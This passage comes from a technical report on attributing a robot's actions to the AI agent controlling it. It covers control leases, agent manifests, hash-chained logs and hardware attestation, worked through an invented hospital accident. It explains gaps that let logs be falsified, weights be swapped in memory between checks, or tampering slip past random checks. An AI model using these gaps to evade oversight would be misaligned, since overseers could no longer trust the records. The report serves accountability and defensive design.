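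German law is more specific about who can get the data and how long they are kept. Authorities that punish traffic offences can ask for them. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs them to make or contest a claim. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, a position paper from Germany's largest motoring club, objected that the law had not settled where the data should be stored or how people entitled to them could get access. The Act leaves the place of storage to a later order from the transport ministry. Data stored only in the car can be lost if it burns, or pass to a new owner when it is sold. In Britain, manufacturers of cars with lane keeping systems have to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them,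 according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

### The ordinary crash recorder

Most new cars have an event data recorder, often called a black box. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the international standard for these recorders. The recorder continuously measures data such as speed, braking and accelerator position, but saves only a few seconds of it around a crash. Chen and Hynd point out that it typically saves data only if the crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so it can miss a collision with a cyclist.

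The recorder also omits most of what would identify a driver. A proposed amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), covers vehicles that either a human or software can drive, yet it excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, information about any user, and the date and time of the crash. Privacy is the likely reason. The three kinds of record compare as follows:

| | Ordinary crash recorder | DSSAD under Regulation No. 157 | Section 63a |
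|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | A severe crash | A change of control, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, collision or failure | A change of control, takeover request or fault |
| What it stores | Seconds of speed, braking and other measurements | The event, its reason and the software's identity | Position |
| Date and time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the human driver | No | No | No |

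Even so, a crash recorder can sometimes settle whether anyone was driving. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S left the road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing the two men inside. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. A local police official told reporters that nobody had been driving, and many people assumed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been in control.

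The NTSB investigated and concluded otherwise. Security camera footage from the owner's house showed him getting into the driver's seat. The crash recorder survived the fire, and its data indicated that people were in both front seats with their belts fastened. In the last five seconds, the accelerator had been pressed as far as 98.8%, and the car had reached 67 miles an hour. When investigators tested a similar car on the same road, Autopilot's steering function was not available. The NTSB blamed the crash on the owner's speeding and loss of control while he was impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

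The pedal measurement was decisive because software can accelerate a car without pressing the pedal. A record of speed alone would have been consistent with either a person or software driving. The positions of the bodies were misleading, as were the positions of the fuel switches in the wreckage of Air India 171.

### Lent cards and takeovers on a robot

A robot's control log can record the wrong agent, just as a tachograph records the wrong driver when someone uses a lent card. Agents can identify themselves with a credential, usually a private key, which they use to sign their requests for control. If someone steals policy C's key and uses it to run a different program, the log will show C. A stolen key is worse than a lent card in that the owner may not notice, because the thief can copy the key and leave the original in place.

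Tachographs can flag a card whose driving periods overlap, since one person can't drive two trucks at once. That check would fail on robots if every copy of C used the same key, because C may legitimately be running in a hundred hospitals at once. Each installation would need its own key. Unlike a human driver, software can be hashed, so a robot that checked the program's hash as well as its key would detect the substitution, unless the thief had also tampered with the part of the robot that does the checking.

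The American "Unidentified Driver" account is worth copying. A robot could log every command that arrives without a valid control lease under a similar account, so that somebody has to explain each missing name. It could also refuse the command. A truck's electronic logging device only displays a warning, presumably because cutting the engine of a moving truck would be dangerous. Stopping a humanoid while it is walking or lifting a patient could be dangerous too, so it might have to finish the movement or lower the patient first. The company that runs the robot should not be the only one to decide who the unexplained commands are attributed to, since it may have to pay for any resulting injury.

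The comparison is weaker for takeovers. Under Regulation No. 157, the system must wait at least ten seconds for a driver to respond to a takeover request before it may begin its minimum-risk manoeuvre, except in an emergency such as a severe failure. In the invented hospital case, the arm struck the visitor three seconds after the handover. A recorder built to the car standard would show the handover and the strike in the right order, but not whose command the arm was carrying out.

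A car's recorder also needs only one entry for who is in control, because either the human or the system is driving. A humanoid running HOMIE has separate controllers for its arms and legs, so a single entry would misidentify the controller of one or the other.

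## Logging who had control and what was commanded

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes continuously recording a robot's sensor readings and internal state. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns that proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The draft would work reasonably well for a robot that always ran the same software, but a robot that changes agents during the day also needs a control log of who held the right to command the body and what they commanded.

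### What the draft standard records

The recorder can be software on the robot's own computer or a separate process that receives data over a network. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. It holds three types of record:

- One meta data record describes the robot. It gives the robot's name and maker, the contact details of a responsible person and, optionally, the version, serial number and operator.
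- One "data data" record describes the log itself, including the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- Many robot data records describe what the robot sensed and did.

A robot data record can store both the value the software commanded for each motor and the value the motor reached. Flight recorders separate the pilots' inputs from the aircraft's response in the same way. The record can also hold camera images, sound, the user's instructions, and a code for each decision with a reason such as "obstacle detected". But the only required fields are the time on the robot's clock and bookkeeping such as the date and the record's size, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing any motor commands.

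No field identifies a model, an agent or a handover. In the hospital case, the meta data record would list the robot, its maker and one responsible person. Because the recorder holds only one meta data record, it couldn't show that agent B took over from policy A at noon. The draft lets makers add their own fields, and a maker could use one to record the agent's identity. Investigators would then have to find out what each maker's added fields contain.

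The default sampling rate is also too low. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. Between the handover at 14:20:00 and the blow at 14:20:03, the recorder would have written one or two motor records and quite possibly no image.

Each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents to reveal accidental damage. Winfield and colleagues call for a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who edits a record can easily compute a new one to match. They published the draft as version 0.1 and asked for comments, and they could close all of these gaps in a later version.

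### A manifest for each agent

The control log first needs a reliable way to name an agent. A manifest does this by listing the hashes of the agent's parts, and a single hash computed from the list can stand for the whole agent:

m = H(H(weights), H(add-on weights), H(instructions), H(settings), H(code))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Add-on weights are a small set of extra numbers that adapt a model to a task without changing the original weights.

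Suppose that on Monday the hospital's receptionist, agent B, has the instruction "When visitors ask the way, point to the right corridor". Overnight someone changes it to "When visitors ask the way, take them by the arm and walk with them". The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Part | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5e1c | 5e1c |
| Add-on weights | a07b | a07b |
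| Instructions | 91d4 | 3c68 |
| Settings | e2f0 | e2f0 |
| Code | 08b9 | 08b9 |
| Whole manifest | 6a3f | d715 |

An investigator who checked only the weights would conclude that nothing had changed, although the receptionist now touches visitors. The manifest hash shows that the agent changed, and the list shows that the change was in the instructions. A hash doesn't reveal the text it came from, so the hospital also has to keep every version of the instructions.

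Agents that keep notes are harder to identify from a manifest. If the notes count as part of the agent, the manifest changes whenever the agent writes something down. The robot could instead hash a copy of the notes at each handover and log later changes as separate events.

B's model runs in the cloud, which creates another difficulty. The hospital can hash B's instructions and settings, but it has no copy of the weights and can record only the model name that the provider reports. That name may not be enough, because the weights can change without notice. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for software agents, lists such changes among the reasons an agent's run is hard to reconstruct.

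Hashing also takes time. A policy with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 GB. A computer that hashes 1 GB a second would need 14 seconds, which is too long for most handovers. The robot would have to hash the weights when it loads them and reuse the result, but someone could alter the weights in memory afterwards. Detecting that requires attestation by protected hardware.

A manifest identifies a version of a policy but doesn't record how that version was made. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes open-source software that keeps this history. It stores recordings of a robot's attempts at a task, the reviews used to choose which attempts to train on, and the exact dataset that resulted, and identifies these files by content hash. The entry for each trained policy also lists its parent policy and the version of the training code. If policy C turned out to swing the robot's arm too widely,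 its developer could look up which recordings it was trained on and who or what had approved them.

The RoboLineage team tested the software on real robots from ARX, Realman and GALBOT. On 500 recorded attempts at 25 tasks, its AI reviewers agreed with human experts 96.4% of the time about what to do with a recording. They let through four of the 194 recordings (2.1%) that the experts had rejected. The history took up 68 KiB per attempt, less than a thousandth of the 72.6 MiB of raw data. With RoboLineage, staff needed 54 minutes instead of 130 for a routine cycle of 30 attempts. But RoboLineage follows a policy only through training, testing and release, and doesn't record which controller commands the robot once it is at work.

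### How Spot's leases work

Boston Dynamics has a working system of control leases in Spot, its four-legged robot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a page for developers, describes how a program gets, uses and gives up the right to move the robot:

1. The program asks for a lease. If nobody holds one, the robot grants it with a number, such as [42].
2. The program attaches the lease to every command. It can delegate control by adding a number, so a navigation service might receive [42, 1] and pass on [42, 1, 1] to the service that moves the legs.
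3. While it works, the program keeps signalling that it is still there. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another program can acquire it.
4. When the program has finished, it returns the lease. The next program gets a higher number, such as [43].

A program can also take a lease from an active owner by force. Boston Dynamics reserves this for people who know what they are taking control from.

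Before accepting a command, Spot compares the command's lease with the newest known lease. The newer lease is the one with the higher number at the first position where the two differ. So [6, 1] is newer than [5, 13], and [1, 2, 11] is newer than [1, 2, 10]. In the documentation's example, a program takes the lease from the operator's tablet and delegates control to Spot's navigation service. If the tablet then sends a command, Spot rejects it because the tablet's lease is older.

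The refusal is useful evidence. In Boston Dynamics' (2022) published message definitions, the robot's reply includes the reason for the refusal, the lease on the refused command, the newest lease, and the names of the current owner's application and user. If the hospital robot logged these replies, investigators could see that B had tried to move the arm after losing control, even though the robot refused the command.

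The definitions also give each lease an epoch, a label that can be replaced with a random one when the lease service restarts. The new label distinguishes a lease 42 issued after the restart from a lease 42 issued before it.

A stale lease still works until another program acquires the robot, and using it makes it fresh again. If B sent its last signal at 13:50 and no other program acquired the robot, B could still move it at 13:58. A log should therefore record when each lease ended, because a holder can keep control after its last signal.

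Other systems use similar rules. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that run laboratory instruments, raises a counter each time an agent gets a lease, so the instrument can reject a task sent under an expired one. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) uses leases to stop two human operators from steering the same robot at the same time. An operator keeps exclusive control as long as she has a control panel open, a task under way or a remote control session.

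Spot's messages name an application and a user, but they have no field for a model or its weights. Monday's and Tuesday's receptionists would look identical if they used the same application name. A robot that changes agents could supply the missing information by requiring each agent's manifest before granting a lease. Its log entry for a handover might then read "Lease 44, policy C, manifest b83e, whole body, from 14:20:00.000".

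### The command record

The log also needs an entry for every motor command. In the hospital robot's log, one might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 13,200,400 |
| Time on the recorder's clock | 14:20:00.800 |
| Lease | 44 |
| Motor | Right elbow |
| Speed that the controller requested | 60 degrees a second |
| Speed after the safety software | 25 degrees a second |
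| Speed that the sensor measured | 25 degrees a second |

The lease number links the command to a controller, and the handover entry links the lease to a manifest. Writing the manifest hash into every command entry would also work, but a SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, about a third of a 100-byte entry.

At 100 bytes per command and 500 commands a second, a ten-hour day produces:

100 × 500 × 36,000 = 1,800,000,000 bytes, or 1.8 GB

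A humanoid with 30 motors would need 54 GB if each motor received 500 commands a second and was logged separately. Video from one camera at 5 megabits a second would add 22.5 GB over the same ten hours. A cheap drive can hold a day's commands and video, but keeping months of video from a fleet would be expensive.

Even the smaller log has 18 million entries a day, so investigators must be able to search it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for software agents that stores different kinds of information in separate fields, including the action the model proposed, the safety checks on it, what the computer actually ran, and hashes of the loaded code. In a simulated incident, the researchers looked for one safety check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field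 in the recorder returned only the correct one. The ordinary log was a plain text format rather than a mature auditing product, so the comparison favors the recorder. It still suggests that a lease number should have its own field rather than be part of a free-text message.

### Movements still running after a handover

A lease check can refuse a command that arrives late, but it has no effect on a command that arrived in time and is still running. One version of the hospital accident shows why this matters:

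| Time | Event | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19:58.5 | The remote operator starts a five-second reach towards a shelf | 43 |
| 14:20:00.0 | The operator signs off and policy C takes over the whole body | 44 |
| 14:20:00.8 | C starts the robot forward at 0.2 metres a second | 44 |
| 14:20:03.0 | The arm, still reaching for the shelf, strikes the visitor | 43 |

If the log recorded only who held the lease, it would show that C had controlled the whole body for three seconds, and C would get the blame. The motor commands show that the reach was commanded under lease 43, provided that the software records the right lease number on each one. The motion software splits the reach into 2,500 motor commands, at 500 a second. Each has to carry lease 43, the lease of the instruction it came from, even though the robot carries out most of them after lease 44 has begun.

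Designers can also prevent the overlap. The simplest way is to discard all unfinished movements at a handover, but an arm that stops halfway may drop what it is holding. Cutting the power is worse, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that it makes Spot fall to the ground.

Another way is to delay the handover until the robot is still. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of leases between skills on a real four-legged robot. It requires a physical robot to confirm that it has stopped or is holding a safe position before another skill can take over. The reference software doesn't fully enforce this rule, because it releases the lease as soon as the cancel function returns. If the robot acknowledges the cancellation before it stops, the next skill takes over while the robot is still moving. *ACAP* (2026), a framework in which several coding agents share a robot,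 similarly blocks a change of ownership while a call to the robot's controller is in progress.

Under a rule like this, the hospital's remote operator would have kept control until the reach ended at 14:20:03.5. C could not have moved the robot forward before then, and the operator might still have been watching the arm.

Short commands also reduce the problem, because the robot has little left to carry out when control passes to another agent. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to send brief commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops if the program fails. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation policy that predicts eight positions ahead but commits only to the nearest before predicting again.

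### Controllers that share a body

Spot's leases can cover the whole body or only the arm, the gripper or the legs. ACAP also gives each group of joints its own owner. The log therefore has to record which part of the body each lease covers.

Separate leases don't make the movements independent, because a robot that steps forward carries its arm with it. In the hospital case, C moved the robot forward at 0.2 metres a second for 2.2 seconds before the blow, a distance of 44 centimetres. If the visitor was standing 30 centimetres beyond the furthest point of the reach, the arm would have missed without C's movement. It would also have missed if the operator hadn't started the reach. If each command carries a lease number, investigators can establish that both controllers contributed to the blow, but they can't determine from the log how to divide the responsibility.

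### When safety software changes a command

The example entry above has three speeds because safety software can change a command before it reaches the motors. Suppose C asks for 60 degrees a second and the safety software cuts this to 25. Logging only the lower figure would make C look more careful than it was, while logging only the higher one would make the safety software seem to have done nothing. If the sensor measures 40, investigators should look for a faulty motor or for someone who pushed the arm. The draft standard's two fields, for demanded and actual values, can't distinguish all of these cases.

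The log should also store the settings that applied to each command. According to Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation*, Spot has a protection that keeps its arm from moving unexpectedly fast, and a program can switch it off for a particular command. Two otherwise identical commands can then produce very different movements.

Some safety actions happen without any lease. Under LAP, anyone can trigger an emergency stop regardless of who holds the instrument. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built, a safety monitor can revoke the right to move without waiting for the language model to finish, and nobody holds that right for a while afterward. Spot cuts its motor power if a program responsible for its software stop fails to check in. If the robot then fell and hurt someone, no agent would have commanded the movement. The robot could reserve a permanent lease number for its built-in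 software. The "Unidentified" account proposed earlier would then contain only unexplained commands.

### Clocks that disagree

Before a program can command Spot, it has to synchronise its time with the robot's. Boston Dynamics' *Using the Timesync Service* shows how a program can measure the difference between the two clocks and a message's round-trip time.

In the standard method, the program sends the robot a message and notes when the reply arrives. Suppose that the remote operator's clock is four seconds slow:

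1. Her computer sends a message at 14:19:56.00 on its own clock.
2. The robot receives it at 14:20:00.05 on the robot's clock and replies at once.
3. The reply arrives at 14:19:56.10 on her computer's clock.

The midpoint between sending and receiving is 14:19:56.05, so the robot's clock is 4.00 seconds ahead. This assumes the message took equally long in each direction. If all the delay was in one direction, the result is wrong by half the round trip, or 0.05 seconds.

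A measured clock difference can also go out of date. DroneDeploy's *clock synchronisation*, a page for users of its robot software, explains that the program recalculates the difference every six hours. If someone changes the computer's clock in the meantime, its timestamps will be wrong. The log should therefore keep the original times along with each measured difference, so investigators can redo the correction.

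Lease numbers show the order of handovers without relying on a clock. A command with lease number 43 belongs to the remote operator's session, whatever timestamp her computer gave it. Within a session, the robot's recorder can number commands in the order they arrive, so there is no need to compare two clocks.

### Making changes to the log visible

After an accident, someone may want to change the log. If the arm's commands carry lease 43, the company that employs the remote operator would benefit from turning the 43 into a 44. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

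hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Changing one entry changes its hash and therefore every hash after it. If the recorder runs out of memory and deletes old entries, it can keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new start of the chain.

The chain alone gives limited protection because anyone can compute H. An intruder who controls the robot's computer can change the entry for 14:20:03, recompute all the later hashes and leave a log that looks consistent. To prevent this, the recorder needs a secret that the intruder can't obtain, or someone outside needs a copy of a later hash.

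A recorder can protect old entries from later forgery by erasing the keys it used to seal them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the idea to 1999 work by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. In a simple version, the recorder starts the day with a secret key k₀, and an outsider keeps a copy. The recorder uses the current key to compute a tag, a kind of seal, for each entry. It then replaces the key with its hash, kₜ₊₁ = H(kₜ), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at 15:00 can use the current key to forge entries from then on, but can't feasibly reverse the hash to recover the 14:20 key and forge a new tag for the accident. The outsider can compute every key from k₀ and check all the tags.

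Copies held by an outsider also protect the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches of 100 and combine their hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until one hash remains. They chain these batch hashes together and publish each one on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. An investigator can check one entry against the published hash using only about seven other hashes, so the hospital could disclose the three seconds before the accident without disclosing the rest of the day's log.

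The researchers tested their recorder on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They made each kind of change at ten places and counted how often their software noticed:

| Change | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
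| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. This is a serious gap for a robot, since the last entry before a crash or power cut may matter most. An owner could also keep two complete logs and show a different one to each party, and publishing a hash was the only defence against this.

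Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on simulated events and 38 real ones from an AI coding agent, but not on robots. Their measurements give a rough idea of whether a robot could use it without delaying its commands. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, and a robot that sends 500 commands a second has 2,000 microseconds between them. But closing a batch took about 4 milliseconds, or 30 with the signature for the blockchain. A robot that waited for each batch to close would miss up to 15 commands, so its recorder has to run separately from the software that moves the body.

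Publishing the hashes of 100,000 events cost about $2.30 at the fees the researchers assumed. The hospital robot's 18 million entries would cost about $413 a day. Publishing one hash a minute would reduce this to about $1.40, but would leave up to a minute of recent entries without an outside copy. The researchers accept that a timestamping service can be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides have agreed to trust it. A hospital, its insurer and the robot's maker could agree on one when they sign their contracts.

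The outsider's copy of the hash proves only that a log with that hash existed. If the log is destroyed along with the robot, nobody can rebuild it from the hash, so the entries also need a backup elsewhere.

### Missing and false entries

These methods protect what the recorder has written, but some events never reach the recorder. NovaFabric collects an agent's run in one package, signs it, adds a timestamp from an outside authority and enters it in a log that allows only additions. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried. It also captured every expected model call and every expected tool call through the standard connection he tested. Yet across ten scenarios it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence a complete record should have contained, because it doesn't yet cover some types of event. He tested it on software agents, not robots.

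NovaFabric can also replay a run using the model's stored responses instead of calling the model again. In ten scenarios it made no new model calls, but only two of the ten runs that used tools finished, because NovaFabric didn't supply the tools' stored results. A later version can supply some of them. Replaying a robot's run would be harder, since the software would need the recorded camera images, and in a replay the physical world would not respond to any action that differed from the original.

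A recorder can also fail while the agent is working. In a later report on the system, also called *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) explains that by default the agent carries on and the recorder just notes its own error. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but a robot near patients should be stricter. It could finish the current movement and then grant no new leases until the recorder works again.

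False entries are the hardest problem. Suppose C sends the command that strikes the visitor, but a fault or tampering makes the logging software record lease 43 instead. The hash chain will include the false entry, the recorder will seal it with the correct key, and the outsider will receive a valid hash. Every later check will succeed, because it can show only that nobody has changed the entry since it was written. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an intruder has taken over the computer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili similarly points out that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. On many robots the maker would hold that key, and the maker may also be a defendant.

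A false entry is easier to expose when companies with opposing interests keep their own records. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a design called Notarized Agents, in which a service that receives a request from an agent signs a receipt for it. A robot could similarly send each controller's company a signed receipt, with the lease number and time, for every command it accepts. The remote operator's company would notice a receipt for a command its operator never sent, and could object before anyone knew the command mattered. The robot's maker could still leave out a receipt, but the records of the company that sent the command would show what was missing. A separate sensor on the motors' power supply could reveal movements that match no command in the log.

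The software that writes the log also needs checking. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using attestation for the part that passes on an agent's commands. They have not built this yet.

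## Proving which model was loaded

The seals and signatures on a log can't reveal that an intruder has replaced the logging software. The replacement could write policy C's manifest into the log, whatever the robot is running, and still sign every entry with the robot's key.

Researchers have replaced software in this way on an industrial robot's handheld control panel, according to *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025). The panel accepted start-up software without checking a signature, so the researchers installed their own, which gave the operator false information about the robot and remained after a restart. Humanoids also mostly run unsigned firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware), according to the survey.

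*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares a signed log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A robot needs similar evidence from a component that neither its owner nor an intruder can rewrite, which in attestation is a protected chip.

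### From power-on to a signed quote

The usual chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It holds a private key that other software can ask it to use but can't read. It also has registers, which are small slots of memory. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash:

new value = H(old value, hash of component)

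Attestation uses these registers as follows:

1. When the robot powers on, the registers start from a known value, such as zero. A small piece of permanent start-up code hashes the next program, extends a register with the result, and only then runs that program.
2. Each program does the same for the next one. The loader hashes the operating system, for example, and the operating system hashes the logging software.
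3. When someone wants proof, they send the robot a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip signs the register values together with the nonce. Engineers call the result a quote.
5. A verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the registers with the values that the correct software would have produced.

A malicious program can't hide its hash, because an earlier program put the hash in the register before it started. The malicious program can extend the register again, but finding an extension that produces the expected value is as hard as breaking the hash function. The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old quote as a new one.

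Some robot computers already have a related protection called secure boot, which blocks unsigned software from starting. Surve and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which check their start-up software against a key fixed in the chip. But if a developer had signed ten versions of a program, secure boot would allow any of them to run and leave no evidence of which one did.

In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published a general architecture for attestation called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). The hospital robot would be the "attester", which produces the evidence. A testing laboratory could be the "verifier", which would check that evidence against reference values, the hashes of the correct software, supplied by the robot's maker and the agents' developers. It would also need an endorsement from the chip's manufacturer to confirm that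 the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The laboratory would send its result to a "relying party", such as an insurer deciding whether to believe the log. RATS separates these roles so that nobody has to rely on a suspect machine's check of itself. For the same reason, the robot's maker would be a poor verifier after an injury.

### Sokolov's four cases

Sokolov tested attestation of an AI agent on a single workstation, using a program that imitates a TPM. He simulated a start-up that filled four registers. The last register represented the model, but it held a stand-in hash instead of one computed from real weights.

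He then created an artificial record of an agent's action and its outcome. He combined a hash of the outcome with a nonce and placed the result in a field that the chip signs along with the registers. The quote therefore tied one outcome to one state of the machine. A simple verifier checked the signature and the nonce, and compared the registers with a recorded good state. Sokolov tried four cases:

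| Case | What he did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | Requested a quote with a fresh nonce | Attested | The signature was valid and the registers matched |
| Swapped model | Put a different hash in the model's register | Contested | The signature was valid but the registers did not match |
| Replayed quote | Answered a new nonce with the first quote | Expired | The quote contained the old nonce |
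| Forged outcome | Presented a different outcome with the first quote | Rejected | The outcome did not match the signed hash |

The swapped model is the most important case for a robot. Sokolov gives each action a second verdict on whether someone had authorised it, based on the log and the owner's rules. An action can be both authorised and contested. For example, the hospital may have approved policy C for cleaning, and the log may record that C was cleaning, while the register shows that the robot had loaded something else. An investigator with only the log would blame C's developer.

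Sokolov presents the experiment as a feasibility test, and it is well short of a working system. An imitation TPM is ordinary software, so an intruder who controls the computer also controls the "chip". He changed a number that represented the model rather than replacing a real model. His verifier didn't check for an endorsement from a chip manufacturer. He also tested only one way that evidence can expire, and didn't test what happens when a certificate lapses.

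Even with a real chip, the quote would prove only that the machine was in a certain state when its software submitted the outcome for signing, not that the model had computed that outcome. Rerunning the model may not show whether it did, because many models choose their outputs partly at random. Investigators would need the exact state of the random number generator, and they would have to reproduce the order in which the graphics chip added its numbers, since rounding makes the total depend on the order.

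*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap for a very small model. It distinguishes attestation, which shows what software a device has installed, from proof of execution, which shows that a particular program ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. On a development board with a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in sensors and appliances, protected code locked the model, ran it on a camera image, and signed the answer together with the model's identity. In timing tests, a run took 1,162 milliseconds, only 0.83 milliseconds more than without the protection, and signing took another 230 milliseconds.

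Their model was only 76 KB, though, and a 14 GB policy is about 180,000 times larger. The board also handled no other events while the model ran, for more than a second at a time. A processor that has to send an arm 500 commands a second could not interrupt them for that long.

### Swapping agents without a restart

Sokolov's verifier compared the registers with a single good state, which suits a machine that loads one model when it starts. The hospital robot changes agents during the day without restarting. Its software could extend a register with the manifest hash of each agent as it loads:

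R₁ = H(R₀, m_A)
R₂ = H(R₁, m_B)
R₃ = H(R₂, m_C)

For agent B, whose model runs in the cloud, m_B covers only the instructions, settings and code on the robot.

The final value depends on the order, so loading A, C and then B would give a different result. But a verifier can't keep a reference value for every possible sequence, since three agents and ten loads already allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The robot can instead send a list of everything it loaded, and the verifier can recompute the register from the list. If the result matches the signed value, nobody has removed, added or reordered an entry. The other registers show whether the software that did the measuring was intact.

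This would prove that the robot loaded A, B and C in that order, but not which of them moved the arm at 14:20:03. Loading C doesn't necessarily remove A from memory, and the register doesn't record the remote human's commands.

Each quote therefore has to be tied to a control lease. When C asks for lease 44, the robot could have the chip sign a quote that includes:

H(nonce, lease 44, manifest b83e, whole body)

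The log entry for the handover would contain this quote. The nonce should come from outside the robot, such as from the insurer's server. If the robot is offline at that moment, RATS allows a trusted timestamp instead, or a number that a server sends to many machines at regular intervals.

Program A might still send commands labelled with lease 44. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for cloud servers, gives a program its secret keys only after checking its hash. A robot could do the same with a key for signing commands under each lease. A valid signature under lease 44 would then have to come from a program that matched C's manifest when it received the key, unless someone had since stolen the key. The remote operator's computer could go through the same check, but that would identify her software, not the person at the controls.

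### Checking 14 GB of weights

A computer that hashes 2 GB a second, twice the speed assumed earlier, takes 7 seconds to hash 14 GB of weights. If the hospital robot started hashing C at the handover, it would finish at 14:20:07, four seconds after the arm struck the visitor. The robot should load and hash C while the remote operator is still working, and grant the lease only after the check succeeds. This requires enough memory to hold a policy that isn't yet in use.

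The robot can also check the weights in pieces. A 14 GB model divides into 3,500 pieces of 4 MB, and each takes 2 milliseconds to hash. If the developer combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, as Bindschaedler and colleagues did with log entries, and puts that final hash in the manifest, the robot can check any single piece with about 12 other hashes. Surve and colleagues suggest protecting robot models with fs-verity, a Linux feature that checks parts of a file in this way as the computer reads them from storage.

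None of this protects weights that are already in memory. An intruder can change them without loading a new file, which leaves the register unchanged. The robot could keep rehashing the weights in the background, but if it could spare only 5% of its hashing speed, each pass would take 140 seconds. That is long enough for an intruder to change the weights, make the robot move and change them back.

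In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between checking software and relying on it. In their experiment, an emergency vehicle in a driving simulator asked a real roadside computer for a green light. Before granting one, the computer had to use a real TPM to show that its own software was intact. It refreshed this evidence every 2 seconds, and its settings tolerated a gap of up to 10 seconds.

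Over 50 trials, a decision took 0.42 seconds on average, and fetching the attestation result accounted for only about 0.03 of that. The evidence itself could be much older. Nikou and colleagues calculated how far away the vehicle has to be when it makes its request, assuming that the evidence may never be older than the time the vehicle needs to arrive:

d = v × (L + a)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, L is the decision time that 95% of trials met (0.56 seconds), and a is the age of the evidence when the request arrives. At 110 km/h, the vehicle must send its request from 17 metres away if the evidence is new, 78 metres if it is 2 seconds old, and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old.

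Old evidence is much harder to pass off as current when a visitor is standing beside the robot. But if the hospital robot checked C's weights in memory at 14:20:01.5 and again at 14:20:03.5, both checks could succeed even if someone altered the weights in between and caused the blow.

Nikou and colleagues also distinguish between requests refused because of altered software, old evidence or a decision that came too late. A robot's log should record the same reasons for refused leases, since a slow network is a very different finding from a replaced model. However, their verifier ran on the same roadside computer it was checking, and they acknowledge that an intruder who took over that computer could ignore the result. A robot should avoid this weakness, for example by using a separate safety computer that refuses to power the motors without a valid result.

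In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made repeated checks fast enough to run alongside a language model. They tested the method on an Android device with an eight-core Arm processor, which is closer to a phone than to a robot. Before release, the developer slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer (one of the model's successive processing stages) contains a hidden watermark. After every 100 tokens, or pieces of words, protected software picks a few layers at random and looks for their watermarks. These checks increased the time per token by 8% to 9% on average, compared with 473% to 626% for running the whole model in protected memory.

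Random checks can miss a change. If the model has n layers, an intruder has altered t of them, and each of r rounds checks k, the chance of missing every altered layer is:

P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 36 layers, four of them altered and four checked in each round. One round misses the change 61% of the time, and ten rounds miss it 0.7% of the time. If the intruder alters only one layer, ten rounds miss it 31% of the time. A robot could also injure someone before the first round of checks.

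AttestLLM's watermark was designed to keep unauthorised models off a device, so it is less useful than a hash for telling two authorised versions apart. AttestLLM also relies on the operating system to report changes to the model's memory. When a check fails, it blocks the model or resets the device, which is fine for a phone but might make a humanoid robot fall over.

### Attestation on robot hardware

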